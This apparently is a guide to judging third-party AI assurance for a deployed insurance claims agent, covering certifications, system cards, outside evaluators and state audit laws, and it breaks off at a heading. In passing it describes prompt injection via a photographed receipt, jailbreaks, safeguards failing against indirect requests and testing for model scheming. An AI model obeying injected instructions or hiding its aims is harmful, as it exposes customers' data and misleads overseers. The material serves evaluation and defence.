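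Certifiers work largely from records and interviews. UL's *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026), a contract from one large certifier, requires customers to hand over technical documents and records of where their data comes from and how they control it. UL issues the certificate once the customer has shown that its management system meets the requirements. Customers must also tell any subcontractors who design or run their AI to cooperate. A software firm can probably make a small contractor comply, but it has little power over a large developer whose model it pays to use.

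The certifier itself should be accredited, meaning a recognised outside body has checked its competence. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). Accreditation for this work is recent. According to Sensiba, an American certifier, the accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, so certificates issued before then were not covered by ANAB accreditation for that standard. An accredited certificate normally names the accreditation body, and buyers can check the certifier's accreditation in that body's public register.

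The certificate's scope is usually a single sentence. The scope on the certificate held by the insurance company's supplier plausibly includes the claims agent, though a scope such as "AI research at the Dublin office" would not. The statement of applicability, a fuller document, lists which of the standard's controls the supplier applies and why it left out any others. Certificates typically last three years, with shorter checks each year, so the agent may have changed many times since the first audit.

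A good management system can also produce an agent that is unacceptable to a particular customer. Suppose the supplier identified wrongful refusals as a risk, set a limit of 2% of valid claims, measured the rate every month and found it was 1.5%. Managers reviewed the figures and recorded that the agent had met its target. A certifier could find nothing wrong with that. But the insurance company's limit is 1 in 200, or 0.5%, and the agent wrongly refuses valid claims at three times that rate. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the supplier to manage its risks, but lets it choose how many wrongful refusals to tolerate.

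The certificate is still useful to the insurance company because a certified supplier must keep a risk assessment, an assessment of the system's effects on people, and the results of its monitoring. The company can ask for the parts of these records about the claims agent. They are first-party evidence, but unlike the certificate, they may contain actual failure rates. If the supplier refuses to share them, the company has learned little from the certificate about how the agent behaves.

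### AIUC-1 certificates for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents that combines an audit of a company's controls with tests of the agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched it in 2025. According to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, a former Anthropic employee leads AIUC, and an Anthropic co-founder is among its investors. These ties may matter to a buyer if the agent runs on an Anthropic model.

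Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in the standard. They fall into six domains, which Joe Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes roughly as follows:

- Data and privacy: policies on customer data, limits on access, and safeguards against leaks and unauthorised training
- Security: simulated attacks, monitoring, and defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads) and jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its rules)
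- Safety: outside testing for harmful output, and human review of output that the system flags
- Reliability: tests for made-up facts and for unauthorised use of tools
- Accountability: named owners, formal approvals, plans for AI failures, and checks on suppliers
- Society: guardrails against misuse for cyberattacks or threats to national security

The data and security domains are directly relevant to the insurance company's worry about disclosure. A claimant could, for instance, hide an instruction in a photographed receipt to see whether the agent obeys it. The reliability domain is only partly relevant to wrongful refusals. A test for made-up facts might catch an agent that cites an exclusion that isn't in the policy, but probably not one that reads the policy correctly and wrongly decides that a suitcase was "unattended".

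Not every AIUC-1 requirement calls for testing. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists requirements for third-party testing at least every three months, but in the society domain a company may "implement or document" its guardrails. Zeltser advises buyers to look up the testing behind the safety and society domains, because documents alone can satisfy some of those requirements.

Certification starts with choosing which agents to assess. Sigman, who works at Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited to audit against the standard, describes four further steps. AIUC first looks for gaps between the supplier's practice and the standard, then helps the supplier close them. Next, it attacks the live system with realistic threats, testing for made-up answers, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful output. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the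 supplier conforms. Most organisations take four to eight weeks.

The auditor and the tester for AIUC certification are different organisations. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of operational controls, covering governance, policies and processes. Sensiba has provisional accreditation to do the same kind of audit. AIUC runs the technical tests itself.

Under AIUC-1, a supplier has its controls reviewed every year and its agent tested with attacks every quarter, according to a press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a cybersecurity nonprofit. Fieldguide reports that certification involves thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents. These cover many kinds of failure, so perhaps only a small fraction involve a stranger trying to obtain a customer's address. The insurance company should ask how many did and how often those attacks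 succeeded. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the yearly audit, so the company should also ask for the latest quarterly results. Sensiba adds that AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so two suppliers with AIUC-1 certificates may have met different requirements.

Since June, suppliers certified to AIUC-1 have been able to display a mark in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of security credentials. The registry makes certificates easier to find but doesn't add an independent assessment, because the mark depends on the same certification and the alliance helped develop the standard.

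The main weakness of the supplier's certificate for the insurance company is that it covers a different system from the one the company uses. AIUC tested version 3.0 as the supplier ran it, but the insurance company uses version 3.2 with its own policy wording and lets the agent read its customer database. A deployer can avoid this problem by having its own system certified. KPMG did so for an AI agent system that it uses itself, joining a list of certified companies that includes the legal AI firm Harvey and the coding firm Cursor. If the insurance company did the same, it could have the tests cover its database permissions, but it would still have to ask AIUC to test for wrongful refusals as the company defines them.

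### Zeltser's criticisms and AIUC's reply

Zeltser considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents, but he has several objections to how the scheme works.

The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which one to submit. The supplier can also choose which tools, data flows and settings to include. A supplier with a low-risk agent that answers questions and a riskier one that pays insurance claims could certify only the first and advertise the certificate to buyers of both. Zeltser tells buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the report refers only to "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

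The supplier also picks its auditor. An auditor that hopes to be rehired next year has a reason not to be the strictest firm on the market. The same is true of SOC 2 audits, though AIUC-1 auditors have less influence over the result because they don't run the tests.

AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard and also accredits its auditors, so the standard rests on the company's own authority. By contrast, ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers can get accreditation from an outside body, and the AICPA governs SOC 2. BSI and Sensiba have outside accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, which is some evidence of their general competence, but that accreditation doesn't cover testing or auditing agents under AIUC-1.

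Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that hold them. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares the scheme to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when debt issuers paid the agencies that rated their debt and ratings became inflated.

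Sigman's account suggests a further conflict, because AIUC helps a supplier fix its gaps and then tests the result. Desai, who runs the firm where Sigman works, wrote that if an evaluator has helped design the controls under review, "its objectivity deserves scrutiny". She was discussing AI developers, and she praised AIUC's work with the AICPA in the same article, but her point applies here too. Fixing faults before the final test makes agents safer, but a supplier may then do better against AIUC's scenarios than against attacks that nobody helped it prepare for.

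AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. AIUC loses money if an agent it has certified and insured causes harm, whereas credit rating agencies had no such stake in the debt they rated. UL, the certifier mentioned above, is a more encouraging precedent. It began in the 1890s as a laboratory that tested electrical products with the backing of fire insurers.

The strength of that argument depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. Coverager reports that the policies cover up to $50 million and that, by AIUC's account, established insurers back them. If those insurers pay most of the losses, AIUC has less to lose from a bad certificate, though the insurers may press it to be careful. The argument is also weaker for suppliers that get certified but never buy the insurance, and for harms that rarely lead to an insured loss. For example, a customer who is wrongly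 refused $300 for a suitcase will probably give up, whereas a data leak affecting thousands of people could be very expensive for an insurer.

AIUC designed its insurance for AI companies, to help them protect their business customers. A deployer can't assume that its supplier's policy will pay for the deployer's losses, so the insurance company should ask whether its supplier bought a policy, what it covers and who would receive the money.

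### The AICPA and AIUC offering

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering is still being piloted, and the AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, expects a full launch in early 2027, so few suppliers will have results to show yet.

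The combination makes sense because each half covers something the other misses. In the former husband's case, the SOC 2 half would show whether the supplier restricts and logs access to customer records, and the AIUC-1 half might show whether a stranger can talk the agent into revealing them. The AICPA's involvement also gives AIUC-1 the backing of an established professional body, which partly addresses the complaint that it depends on AIUC's word alone. But a partnership isn't outside accreditation of AIUC's tests, and the AICPA represents accountants who stand to gain a new line of business. Buyers will have to check that both halves cover the same product, the same version and roughly the same dates.

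### System cards and outside assessments of the model

A system card is a developer's own account of how it tested a model, usually published when the model comes out. System cards often report how the model responds to harmful requests, how well it resists jailbreaks and prompt injection, and whether it has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They contain far more evidence of behaviour than a SOC 2 report, but that evidence is first-party and covers only the model.

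The insurance company should first check that the card is for the model its agent runs on, since developers release several versions under similar names and the supplier may have trained its copy further. The card will not cover refusals of travel insurance claims. Its most useful results for the company are probably those on prompt injection. A poor result there is a strong warning about any agent that reads documents from strangers. A good result is less informative, because the supplier's instructions and tools may change how the model behaves, and the developer may have tested the model with safeguards that the supplier doesn't use.

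Many system cards also mention outside assessors, who may have done very different kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, distinguishes three functions of third-party assessment in a report on its members' practices.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun its tests, which requires a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. Rerunning them can reveal coding errors or show that small changes in wording alter the result. Assessors may instead review the design of the tests, such as whether a quiz on germs measures the ability to build a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. This requires only documents, but it can't catch mistakes in how the developer ran the tests. They may also examine the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that the model is safe, looking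 for gaps such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum acknowledges that documents show how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it works under stress.

Assessors use their own methods to test robustness. The evaluation nonprofit METR has tasks for measuring how well models can do AI research by themselves, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims. Other assessors attack the model's safeguards as a criminal might. The Forum reports that safeguards which block a direct request may fail against an indirect one, so an agent that refuses a direct request for an address may still reveal it when asked indirectly. The results depend heavily on the testers' skill, and users may discover the most dangerous attacks only after release.

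Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or extra staff. A biologist might help design a test that the developer then runs for its own purposes. The Forum says this work doesn't typically examine the developer's assessment. Under ISO/IEC's definitions it may well be first-party work, since the developer controls it. A system card that lists a dozen outside experts may therefore describe no independent check. The Forum also allows a developer's own employees to do some robustness work, if they are independent enough of the team whose work they test.

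For each outside assessor named in a system card, the insurance company should find out which of these jobs the assessor did, what access it had, and whether it published its own account. The Forum's report focuses on extreme risks and leaves out general performance and compliance with regulations. Assessments of this kind can help the company judge the developer, but few will be directly relevant to insurance claims.

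### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

An outside assessment helps the deployer more if the developer fixes the faults it reveals. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for evidence of such fixes. They collected 449 reports on leading models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them.

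The researchers classified 211 findings, a minority of the total, as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then searched for a public response from the company. They counted a response only if it was a specific measure proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly credited the finding.

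The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They found signs that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases led to binding action.

Developers may have fixed some of the faults in the 86%. The study wouldn't count a fix made quietly, or one announced without naming the people who found the problem. Companies also have reasons not to publicise a weakness before they have repaired it. But a deployer can't rely on a repair it can't see. If a published report describes a weakness in the model behind the claims agent, the insurance company should assume the weakness is still there until the developer confirms a fix or a new test shows one. It can ask the supplier to check with the developer, which may answer a large customer privately.

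### Audits that developers have promised or must have

More outside evidence about models may be coming. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on AI developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether the controls work. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed to in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor safety by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. It should also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

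The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will hire them a month before the internal standards are due, so the auditors may have to wait for criteria to audit against. Desai complains that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The insurance company might see a useful report in 2027, but it shouldn't rely on that when planning its own testing.

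Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for such laws, summarises the measures that three states enacted this year. The Illinois law centres on catastrophic risks, so a published audit might reassure the insurance company about the developer's security and management but give no figures on disclosures or refusals in ordinary use.

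California and Virginia have so far concentrated on auditors. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for organisations that verify AI, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. If that ban is as broad as the Transparency Coalition's summary suggests, it could also affect evaluators that deployers hire in California. Virginia's HB 797 only instructs a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend a law.

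All these promises and laws concern the companies that train models. Accountants seem to expect a similar focus on developers. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* (2025) quotes a prediction that audits of how AI functions will mostly take place at developers, while audits at deployers "may focus more on governance". If so, many companies will have an audited model and audited policies, but no outside evidence of how the two work together on a customer's claim.

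### What the documents leave for the deployer to find out

| Document | Object examined | Evidence of behaviour | What the deployer must still find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The supplier's controls over its information systems during a set period | Normally none; perhaps proof that staff recheck the AI's decisions | Whether the agent uses its permitted access properly; how often its decisions are wrong |
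| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The supplier's system for managing AI | None in the certificate; the supplier's own records may contain failure rates | What failure rate the supplier tolerates; what its risk assessments and monitoring show |
| AIUC-1 certificate and quarterly results | One or more agents that the supplier chose, and the controls around them | Attacks on the agent, and tests for leaks, made-up facts and misuse of tools | Whether the version, tools and data match its own; how many tests tried its worst failures; how often the agent refuses valid claims |
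| Joint AICPA and AIUC offering (in pilot) | The supplier's controls and its chosen agents | The same kinds of test as AIUC-1 | Whether both halves cover the product and version it uses, and everything that AIUC-1 leaves open |
| Developer's system card | The model, in set-ups that the developer chose | The developer's own test results | Whether its agent runs the same model; how the supplier's instructions, tools and data change the results |
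| Outside assessment of the model | The developer's tests, its reasoning or the model itself | Plenty if the assessors ran tests; little if they only read documents | What access the assessors had; whether the developer fixed the faults; how the model behaves in its own use |
| Audit under the White House accord or Illinois law | The developer's safety controls, mainly for severe risks | Unknown until auditors publish | When a report will appear and how thorough it is; how its own system handles ordinary customers |

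## Choosing an evaluator and agreeing the terms

After reading its supplier's documents, the insurance company still doesn't know how often its own claims agent discloses customers' data. It decides to pay for a test, and two firms bid for the work. One is an audit firm that has examined insurers for decades but has never attacked a language model. The other is a start-up whose founders tested models at a large developer, but no bank or court has relied on its reports.

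### Judging competence

There is no settled accreditation that a company can use to judge which bidder can do the job. In *Going pro* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, calls the field fragmented and its efforts largely ad hoc. For *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a sequel to its interviews with deployers, Fathom spoke to three people who sell assurance: Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation start-up Humane Intelligence PBC; Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI; and Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN. Brown feels sorry for clients because "they can't really tell who's legitimate". People with superb LinkedIn profiles may never have done this work. Large companies mostly call one of a handful of well-known names.

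Fathom describes a split between people trained in assurance, who know how to weigh evidence, stay independent and take responsibility for a written opinion, and people trained in AI, who know how these systems fail and how to detect the failures. The audit firm has the first background and the start-up has the second. The audit firm might accept a tidy log as proof that the agent protects addresses, without trying to persuade the agent to reveal one. The start-up might find 20 clever attacks and be unable to say whether the agent meets its limit. Desai also thinks neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. The company could ask the two to bid together, as long as one of them takes responsibility for the final report.

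The bidders also need to understand insurance. One of Chowdhury's examples is an AI agent that decides whether a customer's challenge to an insurer is valid. She knows of no ready-made benchmark for such an agent, so the evaluator has to build the test and needs people who can recognize a valid claim.

The company will learn more from a small paid trial than from a sales presentation. Its engineers could make a copy of the agent that holds only invented customer records and plant ten faults in it, such as a permission that lets one spouse read the other's file. If the start-up finds eight and the audit firm three, the start-up is probably better at this part of the work, though with only ten faults, luck may explain some of the gap. The trial can't show how well a bidder finds faults that the engineers never thought of.

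For refusals, each bidder could judge the same 50 closed claims, which two experienced claims handlers have already decided. If a bidder disagrees with the handlers on five of them, its graders are wrong about 10% of the time. If the failure rate they are trying to measure is 0.5%, their own mistakes would far outnumber the agent's.

The company should also ask for the names of the people who will do the work, and read one of the evaluator's past reports, with the client's details removed, using the same six questions it applied to the supplier's documents. Sullivan complains that a clean description of what is being evaluated is "noticeably absent" from current practice, so a bidder who asks about version numbers and database permissions has made a good start. Promises of complete coverage are a bad sign. Brown considers agents the hardest systems to test because they can meet so many different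 situations, and says that an outside auditor can often only attack the system or test its parts one by one, then judge whether the whole is probably safe.

### When the examined company pays

Sullivan accepts that people will always suspect bias when a company pays its own examiner. The insurance company's board wants to know the worst about the agent, but its sales staff want a clean report to show the banks that sell its policies.

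Choosing the scope gives the company subtler influence over the evaluation than paying for it does. Suppose the agent leaks addresses mostly in German conversations on the app, and the company hires the evaluator to test English conversations on the website. The evaluator can work honestly, find no leaks and write an accurate report, but a bank that doesn't read the scope will conclude that the agent is safe.

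An evaluator may also have ties that don't involve payment by the client, such as depending on a developer for early access to models or hoping to work for it later. In a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that losing its official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten its existence. An evaluator whose whole business relies on such relationships has more to lose by publishing unfavourable findings. Expertise is also scarce outside the developers. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely, and Chowdhury told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" at present.

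### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have checked the tool within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 24/30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, but the employer or vendor normally pays for the audit.

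In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's consumer and worker protection department enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the department struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department did little to look for violations unprompted and reviewed the bias audits inadequately. The city has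 agreed to most of the recommended changes.

The Comptroller examined the city's enforcement rather than the auditors' calculations, so the review doesn't show whether paid auditors are lenient with their clients. It suggests that a duty to buy and publish audits achieves little when an employer can ignore it and probably escape notice. An employer with an embarrassing result had an obvious reason not to publish it, so the published audits may look better than the unpublished ones even if every auditor was honest. A bank can guard against this by agreeing with the insurance company on a date for the evaluator's report before testing starts, so that it knows to ask why if no report arrives.

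### Remedies and their weaknesses

The easiest remedy is disclosure. Desai wants assessors to reveal relevant commercial relationships before work begins and to document how they manage conflicts. The insurance company could ask each bidder what it has earned from the supplier and the developer in the past three years, whether its staff own shares in either, and whether it helped design anything it would now test. The start-up's founders may well still hold shares in their old employer. But disclosure does not end the relationship, and readers rarely know how much to discount a report because of it.

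Brown would build accreditation first. Sullivan sees accreditors as overseeing the audit firms and holding them all to the same rules. But accreditors need rules to apply, and Brown also says that no hard standard defines sufficient testing. Until one does, an accreditor can confirm that a firm follows its own procedures without knowing whether those procedures would catch a leak.

Someone other than the company could pay for the evaluation. The think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to use competitions and grants to support a market for outside assessments of general-purpose models. For a deployer, the relying parties are a more realistic source of money. The banks that sell the company's policies could share the cost and choose the evaluator themselves. But some banks would hold back, hoping to read a report others had paid for. The banks might also spend the whole budget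 on testing for data leaks, which could embarrass them, and none on checking whether suitcase claims are wrongly refused. A simpler compromise is for the company to pay a fixed fee and let a bank pick from a shortlist of evaluators.

Governments could also license the evaluators, as in Fathom's plan for independent verification organizations, and remove careless ones. So far Connecticut's legislature has passed only a pilot, and Virginia has only ordered a study. A licence doesn't remove the conflict of interest if companies can shop around for a lenient verifier. The state would have to check the verifiers' work, and New York City had trouble with a similar task.

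Frontier developers will face the same conflict under Illinois's SB 315. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the law will require those with annual revenue above $500 million to commission their own independent audits starting in January 2028. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, arguing that it would create a market for verification and draw expertise out of the developers.

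An independent evaluator can still run a bad test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. In a companion article, the centre, an American advocacy group, sets out eight conditions for effective third-party assessment.

### The dispute over Anthropic's evaluators

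These questions came up in public in autumn 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let outside evaluators work inside the company. It has made different arrangements with two of them.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, which is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better but doesn't exist yet. It also acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards govern what embedded evaluators may see or how they report.

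Six staff from the nonprofit METR have Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic doesn't pay METR. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR's funding comes from individuals, charities and government bodies.

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) quotes the terms on publication in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам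 зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto a METR report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it thinks they were justified.

The legal scholar Evelyn Aswad questioned whether this approach will create meaningful oversight (*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Just Security, October). In September, before Anthropic announced its terms with METR, the blogger SE Gyges argued that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that its people are too close to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong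 social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges replies that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority, because a bank can't remove its examiners. A promise not to veto reports doesn't fully ensure that they are candid, since an evaluator that could lose its access next year may soften its wording without being asked. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

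METR tested the terms in practice with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR said so at the top of the report and added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of material is missing. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check whether it chose the right one.

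A deployer has less confidential information to protect than a developer, and its evaluators rarely need to work on site. It can still adopt the better terms from developers' agreements by giving up any veto over the report, fixing the categories of redaction in advance, and leaving the evaluator free to say what is missing.

### Scope and access

The contract should reproduce the testable claims and the dated record of the agent's set-up, and list what the evaluator won't test. The evaluator could reserve perhaps a sixth of the testing time for its own leads, so that the company can't steer the work away from a weakness. If the company refuses a request to examine something, the evaluator should be free to say so in the report.

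According to MINT Research's summary, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time. A deployer's contract is safer if it gives numbers instead of promising "adequate" access. The insurance company might promise a copy of the agent with invented customers, 20,000 test conversations, the agent's instructions and permissions, interviews with four claims handlers, and six weeks.

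The company can't promise access to systems that belong to others. Its contract with the supplier, the developer's usage policy and the cloud host's rules may each forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, including simulated attacks. If the developer's automatic monitoring flags the tests as criminal activity and suspends the account, the live claims agent could stop working too.

Researchers who test AI have less legal protection than people who look for flaws in ordinary software. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that those who test software can rely on companies' voluntary promises not to take legal action against them, established norms for reporting flaws, and safeguards from the US Justice Department. In March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor" for AI testing.

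Before testing starts, the insurer should get written permission from the supplier that specifies the evaluator, the test dates and the accounts the evaluator will use. The supplier should promise not to suspend those accounts or sue over testing within the agreed limits. It should also either obtain the developer's consent or confirm that the developer's terms don't require it. A developer is unlikely to rewrite its standard terms for one insurer, but it may listen to a supplier that spends far more. The insurer has the most bargaining power before it signs or renews the supplier's contract. If the insurer can't get permission for attacks, the evaluator can still test ordinary conversations but must state in its report that the agent wasn't tested against a dishonest claimant.

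The company should also look for limits on sharing results. Some software companies have long forbidden customers to publish benchmark results without permission, and an AI supplier may use a similar clause. A supplier that does not allow publication might still let the company show the report privately to its board, banks, insurers and regulators, which is usually enough.

### Bad findings, corrections and publication

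If an evaluator reports only to the manager who bought the agent, that manager may not pass on bad findings. The contract should let the evaluator send the full report directly to the board or its audit committee. The fee shouldn't depend on the result. If the company ends the evaluation early, it should pay for the work already done and let the evaluator tell the board why the work stopped. If the evaluator finds a leak that is exposing real customers, it should tell the company the same day. The contract should also specify who informs the supplier.

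The company and the supplier should see a draft of the report, because evaluators make mistakes. An evaluator might count a disclosure as a failure when the customer had authorised a relative to receive the information. Ten working days is a reasonable time to point out such errors. The evaluator should decide which corrections to accept, and print any remaining disagreement in an appendix. Desai says that an evaluator must be able to defend its evidence when a developer disputes a finding or tries to narrow it. If the supplier repairs a fault before the report comes out, the report should give the results from before and after the repair. Otherwise a bank would never learn that the agent had failed. The evaluator should also promise to tell everyone who received the report if it later discovers that it made a mistake.

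A clause on publication modelled on Anthropic's terms could read:

The only material the company may require the evaluator to remove is customers' personal data, legally privileged advice and instructions for repeating an attack. The evaluator marks each removal, and may say whether its conclusions depend on the missing material and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

The company should agree not to quote a favourable sentence from the report in its advertising without also stating the evaluation's scope and main limits. Some companies hire evaluators through their lawyers, hoping that legal privilege will keep a bad report out of court. That protection is uncertain, and a company may lose it by showing the report to a bank, so it should take legal advice before choosing between secrecy and a report that others can rely on.

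### Liability and insurance

Suppose the evaluator finds no leaks, a bank relies on the report, and two months later the agent gives thousands of addresses to a fraudster. Fathom says it is almost entirely unresolved whether the evaluator, the deployer or the developer is liable. It argues that this uncertainty discourages evaluators from entering the field and keeps deployers from using an evaluation as a legal defence.

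A contract can partly settle who bears the loss if an evaluation goes wrong. Evaluators commonly try to cap their liability, often at the size of their fee. If a test costs $150,000 and a leak costs the company $4 million, that cap would leave the company at least $3.85 million short. The company could ask for a higher cap, and for no cap if the evaluator invents results or hides a conflict of interest. Unlimited liability for honest mistakes would deter most small firms, including start-ups with excellent testers, and would be unfair because even a careful test can miss a rare failure.

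The bank has no contract with the evaluator, so it may have no claim against the evaluator if the report is wrong. It can ask the evaluator for a reliance letter, which states that the bank may rely on the report and how much the evaluator would owe for such a claim. Evaluators usually charge for the extra risk.

A high liability cap is worth little if the evaluator can't pay. The company should ask to see the evaluator's professional liability policy, check that its limit is at least as high as the cap, and look for an AI exclusion, which could remove cover for the work the company is buying. Brown wants specialist insurance for AI auditors because general policies weren't designed for the profession. Until such insurance is common, the evaluator can ask its insurer to confirm in writing that its policy covers AI testing. Professional liability policies often pay only for claims made while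 they are in force, so the contract should require the evaluator to keep its cover for several years after the report.

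## Testing the deployed system

The contract gives the insurance company's evaluator six weeks, 20,000 test conversations and two testable claims, one about disclosing customers' data and one about refusing valid insurance claims. The evaluator maps the system, collects realistic and hostile cases, and builds a safe copy of the agent. It then runs the cases repeatedly, grades the results, investigates the failures and writes a report. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, sets out much the same procedure. Most evaluators go through it more than once, because a strange failure often reveals something they left out of the map.

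### What deployers in Singapore learned

Singapore has run the best-documented trial of outside testing for deployers. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), began pairing companies that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. Its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 applications and 16 testing firms. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, an airport's chatbot and a bank's email writer. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and an outside firm had to test the whole application rather than the model alone.

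Deployers worried most about inaccurate answers, breaches of industry rules, and offensive or harmful content. Data disclosure ranked near the bottom, perhaps because 12 of the 17 applications served only the company's own staff. Testers rarely found ready-made benchmarks useful except for harmful content. In 13 cases they struggled to find or create suitable test data, and in five, confidentiality or security rules hindered them. Many of the testing projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Deciding what to test took so much of that time that most testers ran only a few hundred cases.

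The foundation sensibly concluded that deployers should test what matters in their own use, expect to build their own test data, check the steps inside an application as well as its final output, and take care when using language models as graders. The organisers chose not to see the test results. This probably made it easier for companies to join, but it means the report doesn't show how many faults the testers found or whether anyone fixed them. Also, only three of the applications used a language model to direct an agent's work.

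The pilot became a permanent programme in July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme now covers agents too and describes a scheme to recognise competent testers.

### Mapping the system

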